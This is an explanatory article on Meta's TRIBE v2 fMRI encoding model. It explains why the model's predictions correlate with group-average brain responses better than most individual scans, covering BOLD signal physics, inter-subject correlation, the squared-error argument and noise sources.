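# Why TRIBE v2 predicts the typical brain response better than a single fMRI scan does

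## What does an fMRI scan record, and what is a typical brain response?

TRIBE v2, released by Meta in March 2026, is an artificial-intelligence model that predicts how the human brain responds to video, sound and language. It estimates the signal that a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner would record, second by second and place by place, from someone watching a particular film or listening to a particular story. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) compared these predictions with the average response of groups of people whose scans were not used to train the model. The predictions tracked the group's average more closely than most members' own scans did. To interpret that result, it helps to know what a scan contains, because much of what a scanner records has nothing to do with the film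 or story.

### The BOLD signal

An MRI scanner detects radio signals from hydrogen nuclei in the tissue, not the firing of neurons. fMRI uses a setting that makes the strength of these signals depend on the oxygen in nearby blood. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, becomes weakly magnetic when it gives up its oxygen. This disturbs the magnetic field around it and makes the signal fade faster, so spots with more oxygen-poor blood look darker. Researchers call this the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

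Active brain tissue uses more oxygen, which can briefly darken it in the scan. But within about two seconds, blood flow to the area rises by far more than the tissue needs. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026) puts the rise in flow at 30–50% and the rise in oxygen consumption at only 10–15%. The extra blood flushes out oxygen-poor haemoglobin, which raises the signal, typically by only 0.6–0.8% of its baseline. A change that small is easy to lose among fluctuations that have other causes.

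Blood vessels also respond slowly, so the signal peaks four to six seconds after the neural activity and takes about 12 to 20 seconds to settle. If a door slams ten seconds into a film, the response peaks at around 15 seconds and adds to whatever remains of the responses to earlier events. To allow for this delay, d'Ascoli and colleagues use a fixed shift, so TRIBE v2 predicts each stretch of a scan from the stretch of film that ran five seconds earlier. The true delay varies somewhat between people and between brain regions.

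Researchers have not settled how well BOLD reflects neural activity. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, estimated oxygen consumption alongside BOLD in 40 people who did mental calculation and memory tasks. A scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen consumption moved in the opposite direction. This matters little when comparing a predicted scan with a real one, since both are BOLD signals, but it makes either one harder to interpret as a map of neural activity.

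### From a scan to a standard map

*The “Narratives” fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension* (Nastase, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes one set of recordings, made at Princeton, in which 82 people lay in a scanner and listened to "Pie Man", a story its author had told live on stage. The audio lasted 450 seconds, and the scanner took a complete image of the brain every 1.5 seconds, 300 images in all. Each image had 27 slices of 64 by 64 voxels, and each voxel measured 3 × 3 × 4 millimetres. The values of one voxel across all 300 images form a time course, a list of 300 numbers that rise and fall as the story proceeds.

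Brains differ in shape, so voxels with the same number in two people's scans do not cover the same piece of tissue. To make the scans comparable, software reduces the effects of head movement and image distortion, aligns the functional images with a detailed anatomical scan of the same person, and then warps that person's brain onto a standard template. For the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, the template is a surface made up of thousands of points called vertices, which are numbered the same way for everyone.

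TRIBE v2 uses a template of 20,484 vertices. At each vertex, d'Ascoli and colleagues took the signal recorded within 3 millimetres of a point midway through the thickness of the cortex. They rescaled each time course to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, removed slow drifts, and resampled it to one value per second. A 450-second scan then consists of 20,484 time courses with 450 values each.

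The map matches vertices across people only by anatomy, so vertices at the same point can have slightly different functions in different people. This is one reason researchers often blur scans slightly before comparing people.

### Why many people watch the same film

Traditional fMRI experiments present pictures, sounds or tasks in short, repeated trials. Researchers know when each trial began, so they can work out how activity in a responsive region should change over time, then search the brain for regions that show this pattern. The expected pattern is hard to work out for a feature film, because faces, speech, music and plot all change at once.

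*Intersubject synchronization of cortical activity during natural vision* (*Science*, 2004) addressed this problem by using one brain as the model for another. Five people watched half an hour of a popular film in the scanner. Activity at the same place in different brains rose and fell together, both in the areas that handle sight and hearing and in association cortex, which does more than process input from a single sense. Everyone has to receive the same stimulus at the same moments for this method to work, so the scanner usually starts the film. Activity that people share at the same second probably comes from the film, because their private thoughts and head movements aren't synchronized.

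Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation*, put this reasoning into a formula. For one person, at one place in the brain, the recorded signal x at time t is

x(t) = α·c(t) + β·i(t) + ε(t)

Here c(t) is the shared response, the part of the reaction to the stimulus that people have in common. In a listener's auditory cortex, for example, it would include the signal's rise and fall with the sound of the speech. The stimulus also causes the individual response, i(t), but this part differs from person to person. A line in the story might remind one listener of a past event, or two listeners might get the same joke at different moments. The noise, ε(t), is everything in the signal that the stimulus did not cause, such as effects of the scanner, the body or unrelated thoughts. The weights α and β set how much the shared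 and individual responses contribute.

Whether a change in the signal counts as shared response or noise depends on what caused it, not on how interesting it is. Breathing alters blood flow across the whole brain and normally counts as noise. But if a tense scene made the entire audience hold its breath, the resulting change in blood flow would be part of the shared response.

A single scan doesn't show how much of the signal is shared response, individual response or noise. With enough people, the shared response c(t) can be estimated well from the group average, which is the mean response at each moment of everyone given the same stimulus. The shared response is the same in every scan, so it remains after averaging. Individual responses and noise differ between people, so they increasingly cancel out as the group grows. Separating the individual response from noise requires showing the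 same person the same film again, and even that is imperfect because people react less to a film they already know.

A "typical brain response" is an estimate of the shared response, made by averaging the responses of a group. It may not match any one person's response, and it can miss responses that nearly everyone has but at different times. It also depends on the audience. Nastase and colleagues describe an experiment in which two groups heard the same story after short prompts that steered them towards different interpretations. In higher-level regions of the cortex, listeners' responses were more similar to those of their own group than to those of the other group.

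Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, object that projecting each person's data onto a template brain and averaging across people ignores substantial differences in anatomy and function. They prefer to analyse each brain in its own space. Their objection is a strong one for anyone studying individuals, but the average is the natural target for studying how people in general respond to a film.

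### Measuring the match

To measure how similar a scan's time course is to a group average, researchers nearly always use the Pearson correlation, written r or R, which runs from −1 to 1. Here are two short time courses, A and B, with five moments each.

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 | Moment 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (mean 2) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | |
| B (mean 30) | 10 | 30 | 50 | 40 | 20 | |
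| A minus its mean | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 | |
| B minus its mean | −20 | 0 | 20 | 10 | −10 | |
| Product of the two differences | 20 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 90 |

The products are positive when A and B are on the same side of their means, and here they add up to 90. The correlation, r, is this sum divided by a measure of how much the two series vary. The squared differences from the mean add up to 10 for A and 1,000 for B, and the square root of 10 × 1,000 is 100, so r = 90/100 = 0.9.

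The Pearson correlation, r, measures only whether two signals rise and fall together, regardless of their overall size. B's swings are ten times as large as A's and its values are higher throughout, but neither difference affects r. Multiplying every value of B by seven, or adding 100 to each, would leave r at 0.9, while turning B upside down would change it to −0.9. Long, unrelated time courses give a value near zero. A prediction whose swings were all half as large as they should be could still reach a perfect 1 against a group average, so a high score is no evidence that a model predicts the strength of a response correctly.

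Inter-subject correlation (ISC) is the Pearson correlation between people's responses to the same stimulus, at the same place in the brain. Researchers can correlate each person with every other person and average over all the pairs, or correlate each person with the average of everyone else in the group (the leave-one-out average). The two methods give quite different numbers. Including the person in the group average would inflate the correlation, because their own noise would be in both of the responses being compared. If ten people's scans were unrelated noise, each scan would still correlate at about 0.32 with the average of all ten.

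The leave-one-out method gives higher values because averaging removes most of the noise from one of the two signals being correlated. In an example from Nastase and colleagues, the shared response makes up half of each person's signal. Two people's signals then correlate at about 0.5, while one person's signal correlates with the average of many others at about 0.71. Because the same data can give either figure, an ISC value is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

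Measured ISC varies widely across the brain. Across the Narratives stories, Nastase and colleagues found a mean leave-one-out ISC of 0.55 in the left early auditory cortex and 0.49 in the right. These regions track the sound of the story directly. The signals were also averaged over each region before people were compared, which removed some noise. Temporal and frontal language areas also showed high values, while other parts of the cortex fell below 0.10, the researchers' cut-off for their map.

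### Encoding models

An encoding model predicts a brain response from the stimulus alone, rather than from another person's scan. In the standard procedure, which Dupré la Tour and colleagues set out, the researcher first converts the film or story into features, which are numbers that describe each moment, such as the amount of motion in each part of the screen or the kinds of object in view. A regression then finds the weights with which those features best reproduce the recorded signal in each voxel, of which a typical dataset has about 100,000. It uses several time-shifted copies of each feature to allow for the delay in the blood's response. The researcher then tests the model on recordings held back from the fitting, usually by correlating the predicted time course with the recorded one. Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language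 Representations in the Brain*, used this procedure on three of the Narratives datasets and fitted a separate model to every listener. Their features measured how much each word of a story contributed to a language model's predictions of the next word.

TRIBE v2 is a larger-scale encoding model. It takes features from three existing AI models, one each for video, sound and text, and a single network uses them to predict a time course for each of the 20,484 vertices. The output has the same format as a processed scan, so researchers can correlate a prediction and one person's scan with the same group average to see which is closer.

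## What did Meta compare, and what did it find?

Using four fMRI datasets, d'Ascoli and colleagues found that TRIBE v2 matches a group's average response better than most members' own scans do. Meta announced the model on 26 March 2026, and the paper describing the comparison is dated 7 May. They compare R_group, the correlation between the model's prediction and the group average, with group-predictivity, the correlation between one person's scan and the group average.

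### The four test datasets

All four datasets came from earlier studies by other researchers. People listened to speech in two of the studies and watched films in the other two. D'Ascoli and colleagues chose studies that had scanned many people for a short time each, because a reliable group average requires many people.

The two speech datasets are Narratives, which includes "Pie Man", and Le Petit Prince, in which people heard an audiobook of the French children's story in one of several languages. In the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database (NNDb), each person watched one of ten full-length films. In the Human Connectome Project (HCP), a large American effort to map the brain, everyone watched the same hour of film.

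| Dataset | People | Hours of scans | Hours of film or audio | Average number of scans per moment | Scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narratives (speech) | 321 | 146.6 | 4.4 | 33 | 3 tesla |
| Le Petit Prince (speech) | 112 | 180.2 | 4.8 | 38 | 3 tesla |
| NNDb (film) | 86 | 160.6 | 19.4 | 8 | 3 tesla |
| HCP (film) | 176 | 178.7 | 1.0 | 176 | 7 tesla |

The number of scans per moment is how many people's responses go into each point of a group average. It is roughly the hours of scans divided by the hours of film or audio, and it varies far more across datasets than the number of participants does. NNDb has 86 participants, but they were spread over ten films, so a typical NNDb average combines only eight or nine people. The HCP average combines about 176.

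Groups also differ in size within a dataset. In *RABBiT*, Moussa and Toneva (2026) tested their own speech model on seven of the Narratives stories, which had 18 to 82 listeners each. They also used the English version of Le Petit Prince, which had 49.

The tesla is the unit of magnetic field strength, and a stronger magnet gives a stronger signal. d'Ascoli and colleagues say HCP has the best signal-to-noise ratio of the four, partly because of its scanner and partly because so many people watched the same film. They report 176 HCP participants in one place and 167 in another. The larger number fits their count of 704 scanning sessions, which is four per person.

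### Who the model learned from

TRIBE v2 did not learn from the people in these four datasets, though many accounts suggest it did. Meta wrote in its announcement, *Introducing TRIBE v2* (26 March 2026), that an earlier version had learned from four people and that the new one drew on "more than 700 healthy volunteers". The Decoder reported in *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts* that the model had trained on over 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people.

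Only 25 of the project's 720 people provided training data, about 452 hours of it. The other 695, with 666 hours of scans, were the test set. The number of people used for training therefore grew from four in the earlier version to 25.

Those 25 people spent an average of about 18 hours each in the scanner, compared with just under one hour for the people in the test set. Four of them, who watched the sitcom *Friends* and several films, account for 269 of the 452 hours of training data, or three-fifths. Eight people listened to stories from the podcast The Moth (86 hours), ten watched three-second video clips (62 hours) and three watched silent videos (35 hours). d'Ascoli and colleagues chose to use many hours from a few people because earlier research had found that encoding models learn better from this than from a little data from each of many people.

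The comparison depends on this split. If the model had trained on the 695 people's scans, it could have learned features specific to their group averages, including leftover noise, and a high R_group would prove little. The test is zero-shot, meaning the model was not trained on data from these people or studies, though its training data did include other people watching films and listening to stories. In a separate experiment, d'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned the model on some of the test participants' scans, but the group comparison does not use those versions.

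### How the comparison works

Suppose that 82 people have listened to "Pie Man" in a scanner. The comparison then takes five steps.

1. Feed the story to TRIBE v2. The model has no scans from these listeners, so it uses an output layer meant for people it has no data on. It produces one prediction for the whole group, with a value for each second at each vertex.
2. Average the 82 listeners' scans at each vertex, second by second. This gives the group average.
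3. At each vertex, correlate the prediction with the group average over the length of the story. Then take the mean of these correlations across the vertices. The result is R_group.
4. Put one listener's scan in place of the prediction and do the same. The result is that listener's group-predictivity. Repeat this for the other 81.
5. Count how many of the 82 listeners score lower than the model.

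Moussa and Toneva, who adopted the measure from d'Ascoli and colleagues, write the third step as a formula:

R_group = mean over vertices v of corr( ŷ(t, v), ȳ(t, v) )

Here ŷ is the prediction, ȳ is the group average, and corr is the Pearson correlation over time t.

For example, if five listeners had group-predictivities of 0.08, 0.15, 0.20, 0.27 and 0.43, the median would be 0.20. A model with an R_group of 0.40 would score twice the median and higher than four of the five listeners, but the fifth listener's scan would still predict the group average better than the model would.

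The target throughout is the group average. No step checks whether the prediction resembles the response of any particular listener.

### The result

R_group was higher than most individuals' group-predictivity in all four datasets, for both speech and film. The gap was widest in HCP, where R_group was near 0.4, about twice the median individual's group-predictivity.

d'Ascoli and colleagues give no figures in their text for the other three datasets. Nor do they state what proportion of people the model beat in any of the four, so "most" could mean 55% or 95%. Their significance tests compare models with one another and do not cover the difference between the model and the people.

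Even the better of the two HCP scores is modest. Squaring a correlation gives the share of one signal's variance that the other accounts for. At a vertex where the prediction's correlation is 0.4, it accounts for 16% of the variance in the group average, while a scan with a correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4%. The model's prediction matched the group average much better than the typical viewer's scan did, but it left most of the average's variance unexplained.

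A single score for the whole cortex also hides large differences between regions. When d'Ascoli and colleagues tested the model on new recordings from the people it had trained on, its accuracy peaked in the temporal lobes for podcasts and in the visual cortex for silent videos. When someone listens to a story in the dark, the story drives little of the activity in their visual cortex, so a model can predict little of that activity from the story.

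The gap was widest in HCP. d'Ascoli and colleagues point to the quality of the data, citing a better scanner and a larger group, but these should have different effects. A better scanner makes each person's own scan cleaner, which should bring people's scores closer to the model's. A larger group makes the average cleaner, which raises the model's score and people's scores in about the same proportion and so widens the difference between them. Group size is therefore the likelier explanation for a wide gap, though it would not by itself explain why the model's score was double the median. Training on data from the same type of scanner cannot be the reason, because all the training data came from 3-tesla machines.

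Meta released the model's code and weights, so other researchers can check the model's results in the comparison. Moussa and Toneva ran TRIBE v2 on several of the Narratives stories and obtained whole-brain R_group values within the range that d'Ascoli and colleagues reported.

### Does a simpler model also beat the median person?

d'Ascoli and colleagues put a second model through the same test. It takes the same features from the same three AI models as TRIBE v2 and learns from the same scans. The difference lies in the middle. TRIBE v2 has a transformer, a type of neural network that can combine information from any moments within a 100-second stretch of film or speech. The simpler model has a linear filter there, which computes a weighted sum over nine consecutive time points. d'Ascoli and colleagues let it train for up to 30 passes through the data, twice as many as TRIBE v2, because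 it learned more slowly.

This linear baseline helps show how much of TRIBE v2's result comes from the model itself. The baseline's output contains no heartbeat or head movement from the people in the test, so it has the same basic advantage over a scan as TRIBE v2 does. If it also beat the median person's scan, that would suggest the scan is fairly easy to beat, and the result would owe more to the weakness of a single scan than to the strength of Meta's model. If it didn't, more of the result would be due to the transformer.

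d'Ascoli and colleagues plot the linear model's R_group as a bar beside TRIBE v2's, with a dot for each person's group-predictivity, but their text doesn't give its value or compare it with the median person's. They do report that TRIBE v2 was significantly more accurate than the linear model in every dataset when both predicted new recordings from the people they had been trained on. This shows that the transformer helps, but the linear model could still predict the group response better than a typical scan does.

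### Missing details

The paper gives no noise ceiling for R_group, which is the highest correlation a perfect model of the shared response could reach. That ceiling is below 1 because a group average still contains some noise. An R_group of 0.4 could therefore be close to the limit or far below it. The individual scores cannot serve as the limit, since the model exceeded most of them. d'Ascoli and colleagues argue that the model has room to improve because its accuracy at predicting individual scans kept rising as they added training data, with no sign of levelling off.

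They also do not break the results down by group size. A model can score lower against an average of eight people than against an average of 176 because the smaller average is noisier. The four datasets differ in scanner, stimulus and group size, so comparing them does not separate these influences. Narratives would allow a cleaner test, because the stories that Moussa and Toneva used from it were all speech and had between 18 and 82 listeners each.

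A third gap is that d'Ascoli and colleagues describe group-predictivity in two ways. In the main text, they define it as the correlation between a person's response and the group's. In the caption to the results chart, they correlate each person with the average of the rest of the group. Both versions are common, and *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) lists them as trial-to-mean correlation, where the average includes the person, and leave-one-out correlation, where it doesn't.

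Including a person's own scan in the group average raises their score, and the gain is larger in smaller groups. In HCP the gain would be small, since unrelated noise would score only about 0.08 in a group of 176. In an NNDb group of eight or nine it would score about 0.34, and the model would have had to exceed that to beat most viewers. The caption's version is therefore more plausible, at least for NNDb. If the main text is right instead, the model beat most people even though their scores were inflated.

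Whether the average includes the person being scored also matters more in some parts of the brain than in others. Moussa and Toneva scored listeners to three Narratives stories both ways. When they left the person out, scores dropped substantially in frontal and parietal language regions but stayed fairly stable in early auditory regions.

### How the claim changed in the retelling

D'Ascoli and colleagues claim that TRIBE v2 estimates the group response more accurately "than the recording of most individual subjects". In its announcement, Meta claimed only that the model consistently outperformed standard modelling approaches, and did not compare it with scans.

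The Decoder opened its article by reporting that the model often matched the typical response better than "any single person's scan". This suggests that no one's scan did better than the model, which is more than d'Ascoli and colleagues claim. Further down, the article faithfully reports the paper's finding that the model's predictions correlated more strongly with the group average than most individuals' scans did.

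The newsletter *Meta Open-Sources TRIBE v2* says Meta's paper found that predictions are often "more representative of a typical human neural response" than a real scan. This paraphrase is reasonable because it keeps the typical response as the target. But the newsletter also calls the output "a pristine signal of pure cognitive processing", which is hard to reconcile with a correlation of 0.4. TRIBE v2 also predicts the BOLD signal, which reflects blood flow rather than cognition itself.

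The strongest wording, "more accurate than a real brain scan", comes from Smith (2026), in *Meta's TRIBE v2 Predicts Brain Activity from fMRI Data*, an article labelled "AI-Generated". The article attributes the phrase to an announcement on social media, but neither Meta's announcement of 26 March nor the paper of 7 May contains it. Smith adds that such a claim needs a defined measure of accuracy. D'Ascoli and colleagues used correlation with the group average, and a scan that correlates poorly with that average may still be an accurate recording of the person in the scanner.

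## How can a model trained on noisy scans give a cleaner signal than a scan?

Every scan in TRIBE v2's training data mixed the brain's response to a film or story with noise. But the model's only input is the film or story itself, which doesn't show when a particular person will move their head or get distracted. Since the model can't predict these events, its best prediction is the average response to each moment, which contains very little of the noise in any one scan.

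### From film to predicted response

Three existing AI models first convert the stimulus into features, twice per second. They are frozen, which means that Meta's training left them unchanged.

| Input | AI model | What the features for one moment draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Video | V-JEPA 2 | 64 frames from the preceding four seconds |
| Sound | Wav2Vec-BERT 2.0 | A chunk of audio up to 60 seconds long, including sound that comes later |
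| Text | Llama 3.2 | The words spoken at that moment and up to 1,024 words before them |

d'Ascoli and colleagues compress the features from each model to 384 numbers, so 1,152 numbers describe each half-second. A transformer with eight layers then processes 100 seconds at a time, or 200 sets of features, so the prediction for one line of dialogue can depend on a scene from a minute earlier. The transformer's output goes from two sets of numbers per second to one, and a final layer turns each set into a predicted brain response. For every location in the brain, this layer computes a different weighted sum of the same numbers.

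The model also has to work when an input is missing, as with a podcast or a silent film. So during training, d'Ascoli and colleagues randomly blanked out each of the three inputs 30% of the time, always leaving at least one.

The locations are the 20,484 vertices of the cortex and, in a separate set of predictions, 8,802 voxels in eight deeper brain regions, such as the hippocampus, for a total of 29,286. The Decoder reported 70,000 voxels, a number that does not appear in the paper. It may come from multiplying the 1,000 regions in the earlier version of TRIBE by the "70x resolution increase" that Meta claims over similar models. The released model predicts only the cortex. Brain Encoding Response Generator's *fmri-dascoli_2026-tribe_v2*, a guide to using the model in an independent software toolbox, lists 20,484 outputs.

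### The "unseen subject" layer

People's brains respond differently, so TRIBE v2 has a separate final layer for each of the 25 people in its training data. Each layer can capture lasting features of one person's responses, such as a face-selective area that lies slightly further forward than usual. None of these layers is right for someone outside the training data.

D'Ascoli and colleagues added an "unseen subject" layer for people the model wasn't trained on. During training, the model uses this shared layer in place of the person-specific layer a random 10% of the time. The documentation for Meta's *neuraltrain.models.common.SubjectLayers* describes this step as replacing the person's number with that of a shared "dropout subject". The shared layer is in effect trained on a random tenth of the scans from all 25 participants.

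The shared layer has no information about whose scan it is predicting, so when two people's scans differ at the same moment of a film, it has to produce one compromise prediction for everybody. It trains on only a tenth of the examples, but the transformer that feeds it trains on all of them.

The paper describes a second source of information about the person, a set of learned numbers added to the features before they enter the transformer. If the model kept these numbers while bypassing the final layer, it would still have information about the person's identity. The released model's shared layer receives no such information, because this option is switched off in the training settings published in Hugging Face's *Add model card, safetensors weights, config, build_args and fsaverage5 mesh*, a copy of Meta's release on a site for sharing AI models.

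### Why the best prediction is an average

Training adjusts the model to reduce its mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded values across all the examples. Squaring makes large errors count for much more than small ones.

Suppose that five scans record the values 1.1, −0.6, 0.9, −0.4 and 0.5 at the same vertex, at the same moment of a film. The model must give one number for all five. Their mean is 0.3, and no other number has a smaller squared error:

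| Prediction | Mean squared error | Part due to the spread of the readings | Part due to the prediction's distance from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.558 | 0.468 | 0.090 |
| 0.3 | 0.468 | 0.468 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.508 | 0.468 | 0.040 |
| 1.1 | 1.108 | 0.468 | 0.640 |

The third column is the same in every row because the prediction doesn't affect how much the readings differ from each other. Only the last column depends on the prediction, and it is zero when the prediction equals the mean. Predicting 1.1 matches the first scan exactly but is the worst choice in the table.

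If the true shared response at that moment were 0.25, the prediction of 0.3 would miss it by 0.05. The closest of the five scans would miss by 0.25 and the furthest by 0.85. The mean would be this close only by luck, since the mean of five readings this scattered would typically be off by about 0.34. The mean of 500 would typically be off by about 0.03.

The same split holds for any stimulus and any model. Let s be the stimulus, y the value that a scan records, and f(s) the model's prediction. Let m(s) be the conditional mean, which is the average of all the values that scans would record for that stimulus, across people and repetitions. Then

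E[(y − f(s))²] = E[(y − m(s))²] + E[(m(s) − f(s))²]

where E stands for the average over all cases. To derive this, write the error y − f(s) as (y − m(s)) + (m(s) − f(s)) and square it. This gives the two squares in the formula plus twice the product of the two differences. For a given stimulus, m(s) − f(s) is a fixed number, while y − m(s) averages to zero because m(s) is the mean of y. The product therefore averages to zero and drops out.

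The first term on the right is the variation between scans of the same stimulus. It includes noise and, for the shared layer, individual responses. No model that receives only the stimulus can reduce it. Training can reduce only the second term, which is the model's distance from the conditional mean, so it pushes the prediction towards that mean.

The conditional mean is the shared response, which a group average also estimates. TRIBE v2 therefore has an advantage over scans in this comparison, because training pushes its predictions toward the same target that d'Ascoli and colleagues score them against. A person's scan records that person's own response and isn't adjusted to resemble anyone else's.

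The argument also holds when predictions are scored by correlation, because no prediction made from the stimulus alone can correlate better with the scans than the conditional mean does.

A model can have a large training error and still be very good. TRIBE v2's recordings are rescaled to a variance of 1, so a model that always predicted zero would have a mean squared error of 1. If the stimulus determined 10% of the variance at some vertex, a perfect model would still have an error of 0.9, almost all of it from noise in the scans its predictions are compared with.

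### Earlier work on learning from noisy examples

Image researchers had used this property of squared error years before TRIBE v2. *Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues, 2018) explained it with repeated, unreliable measurements of a room's temperature. The mean of those measurements has the smallest squared error, and adding noise that averages to zero does not change the best answer. The paper concluded that a neural network could learn to clean up images without any clean examples.

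In their first test, Lehtinen and colleagues trained a network to turn a grainy photograph into a second copy with different grain. The network could not do this, because nothing in the first copy predicts the grain in the second, and its training error did not fall. But its output became clean. Compared with the original photographs, the output scored 31.61 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, while that of an identical network trained on clean photographs scored 31.63.

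Noise2Noise repeated the test with anatomical brain MRI scans, after discarding about 90% of the data behind each image. The damaged images scored 20.03 decibels. A network trained only on pairs of damaged images raised this to 31.74, compared with 31.77 for a network trained with complete images.

*Noisier2Noise* extended the method to need only one noisy copy of each image, and physicists used Noise2Noise to remove electronic noise from the signals of a germanium radiation detector. Their paper, *Performance of a convolutional autoencoder designed to remove electronic noise* (2022), cautions that the argument is exact only with infinite data. With a limited number of noisy examples, the network also learns some of their noise.

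Unlike these systems, TRIBE v2 receives no scan when it predicts a new group's response, whereas a Noise2Noise network receives a noisy image and returns a cleaner version of it. This separates TRIBE v2's prediction from scan noise more completely, but the model also can't recover anything about a person's response that the film doesn't determine.

### How 25 people can be enough

If TRIBE v2 only averaged different people's responses to the same moment, its predictions would still be noisy. Four people watched *Friends* and the feature films, and the podcast recordings amount to about five scans per moment of audio. Averaging four scans only halves the typical size of the noise.

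The model can do much better because it also pools similar moments from different stimuli. The *Friends* and film recordings cover 64.5 hours of material, in which thousands of times a face appears, someone starts talking or music fades in. The transformer and the final layer use the same weights for all these moments, so adjusting them to better predict the response to one face also changes the predictions for other faces. The response to faces pushes the weights the same way each time, while noise tends to cancel out because it pushes them up at one moment and down at another.

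Because the model has learned how responses depend on the features, it can also predict the response to a film that nobody in its training data has watched, without needing an average response to that film.

Lehtinen and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of noisy images should cover more photographs or include more copies of each. With 2,000 images in total, a network learned more from two noisy copies each of 1,000 photographs than from 20 copies each of 100. The experiment used photographs with artificial noise, so it does not establish the best design for an fMRI study. It does show that a network can benefit more from variety than from repetition, even with too few copies of any one image to average the noise away.

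They also derived how quickly the noise shrinks as examples are added. When the errors are unrelated, the variance they add to the estimated mean is their average variance divided by the number of examples. Related errors cancel more slowly. Because fMRI noise changes gradually, ten consecutive seconds of a scan contain fewer than ten independent readings.

Pooling data across people also helps. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025), which describes the earlier version of the model, compared one model trained on four people with a separate model for each person. The joint model's predictions had a mean correlation of 0.31 with the individuals' scans, against 0.29 for the separate models. The gain was small, probably because each person had already supplied dozens of hours of data. Removing the transformer had a much larger effect, lowering the correlation to 0.23.

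A network this large could also memorise the noise in its training scans. To guard against this, d'Ascoli and colleagues set aside some of the films and stories, and stopped training when predictions of brain responses to them had not improved for three passes through the data.

However, scanning the same people for more hours does not make them more typical. For films with dialogue, the model largely learns the average response of the four people who watched *Friends*, so its predictions will include any response that those four share but most people lack. The model still matched groups of people it had not been trained on better than most members of those groups did, which suggests that these peculiarities are small compared with the noise in a single scan.

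### What the training does not remove

The argument requires errors to average to zero for each stimulus. Lehtinen and colleagues tested a case where they don't by covering photographs with random text. A network trained with squared error shifted the pictures towards the average colour of the text, a medium grey. More examples would not have helped, because the text shifted the average the network was learning.

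If most viewers laugh at the same joke while being scanned, their heads move at the same point in the video, and the resulting distortion appears in their average response. TRIBE v2 would learn this distortion along with the brain's response, and it would score higher for reproducing it because the group average used to test the model would contain the same distortion.

Some of the signal the model predicts does not seem to come from neurons at the predicted location. D'Ascoli and colleagues found that text and sound each helped to predict the signal in parts of the ventricles, fluid-filled chambers in the brain that contain no neurons. The signal there may have spilled over from neighbouring tissue, or it may reflect changes in blood flow or fluid that follow the film.

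Slow drifts are another source of predictable error. The recorded signal can rise or fall over a session for reasons unrelated to the stimulus. If it usually falls, a model with some clue to how much time has passed can improve its score by predicting higher values early in the session and lower ones later. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that TRIBE v2's long window let it exploit drifts in this way, which raised its scores in areas that were otherwise hard to predict. The problem was worst in the podcast and silent-video data.

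They therefore detrended each recording, removing its slow drift, before training. This lowered the model's scores considerably, but the lower scores are better evidence that it predicts responses to the stimulus. The data for the earlier version of TRIBE were not detrended, so the two versions' scores are not directly comparable. The released settings include detrending but no high-pass filter, a stricter step that removes all fluctuations slower than a chosen speed, so some slow drift may remain.

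The model can also miss part of the true average because its features leave out some information, such as where things appear on the screen. When two moments have the same features but produce different brain responses, the model predicts something in between for both. Lehtinen and colleagues describe the same effect in networks that enlarge small photographs. Many sharp images could have produced the same small one, so the network produces their average, which is blurry. *Noisier2Noise* (2019) notes that clean training images would not remove this uncertainty. Similarly, cleaner scans would not supply TRIBE v2's missing features.

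Even when the features contain the necessary information, the trained model may not use it in the best way. In the earlier version of TRIBE, the full model predicted activity in the primary visual cortex less accurately than a video-only version did. The full model had the same video features, so in principle it could have done at least as well by giving sound and text no weight for that region.

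Averaging repeated predictions does not reduce these errors, because TRIBE v2 gives the same prediction each time it runs on the same film. Averaging two viewers' scans does bring the result closer to the shared response, because the noise in each scan is different.

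## Why does one person's scan match the group so weakly?

In HCP, the median viewer's group-predictivity was about 0.2. Values are similarly low for stories. For several Narratives stories, Moussa and Toneva report a leave-one-out ISC of about 0.27 in the primary auditory cortex, 0.10 in Broca's area (a language region of the frontal lobe), and 0.04 at the very front of the brain.

Scanner noise is one of several reasons that one person's scan matches the group so weakly. Others are the person's heartbeat, breathing and head movements, brain activity unrelated to the film, and real differences between people.

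### Noise from the equipment

Thermal noise is random electrical noise that arises in the body's tissue and, to a lesser extent, in the scanner's electronics. *Sources of fMRI signal fluctuations in the human brain at rest* (Bianciardi, Fukunaga and colleagues, 2009) compared it with other sources of noise in eight people who lay in a 7-tesla scanner with their eyes closed. The researchers isolated the thermal noise by running the scanner without the radio pulses that normally produce a signal. They also recorded each person's pulse and breathing and calculated how much of the signal followed them. They tentatively attributed the rest to spontaneous brain activity.

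| Source | Typical fluctuation in one voxel of the visual cortex, as a percentage of the signal |
|---|---|
| Slow drift | 3.0 |
| Spontaneous brain activity | 2.9 |
| Thermal noise | 2.1 |
| Changes in the rate and depth of breathing | 0.9 |
| Changes in heart rate | 0.9 |
| Individual breaths and heartbeats | 0.6 |

Drift can come from the scanner, slow head movement or gradual changes in the body. d'Ascoli and colleagues removed most of it by detrending their data. Squaring the other figures suggests that spontaneous brain activity accounts for roughly 57% of the remaining variance, thermal noise for 30%, and heartbeat and breathing together for 13%.

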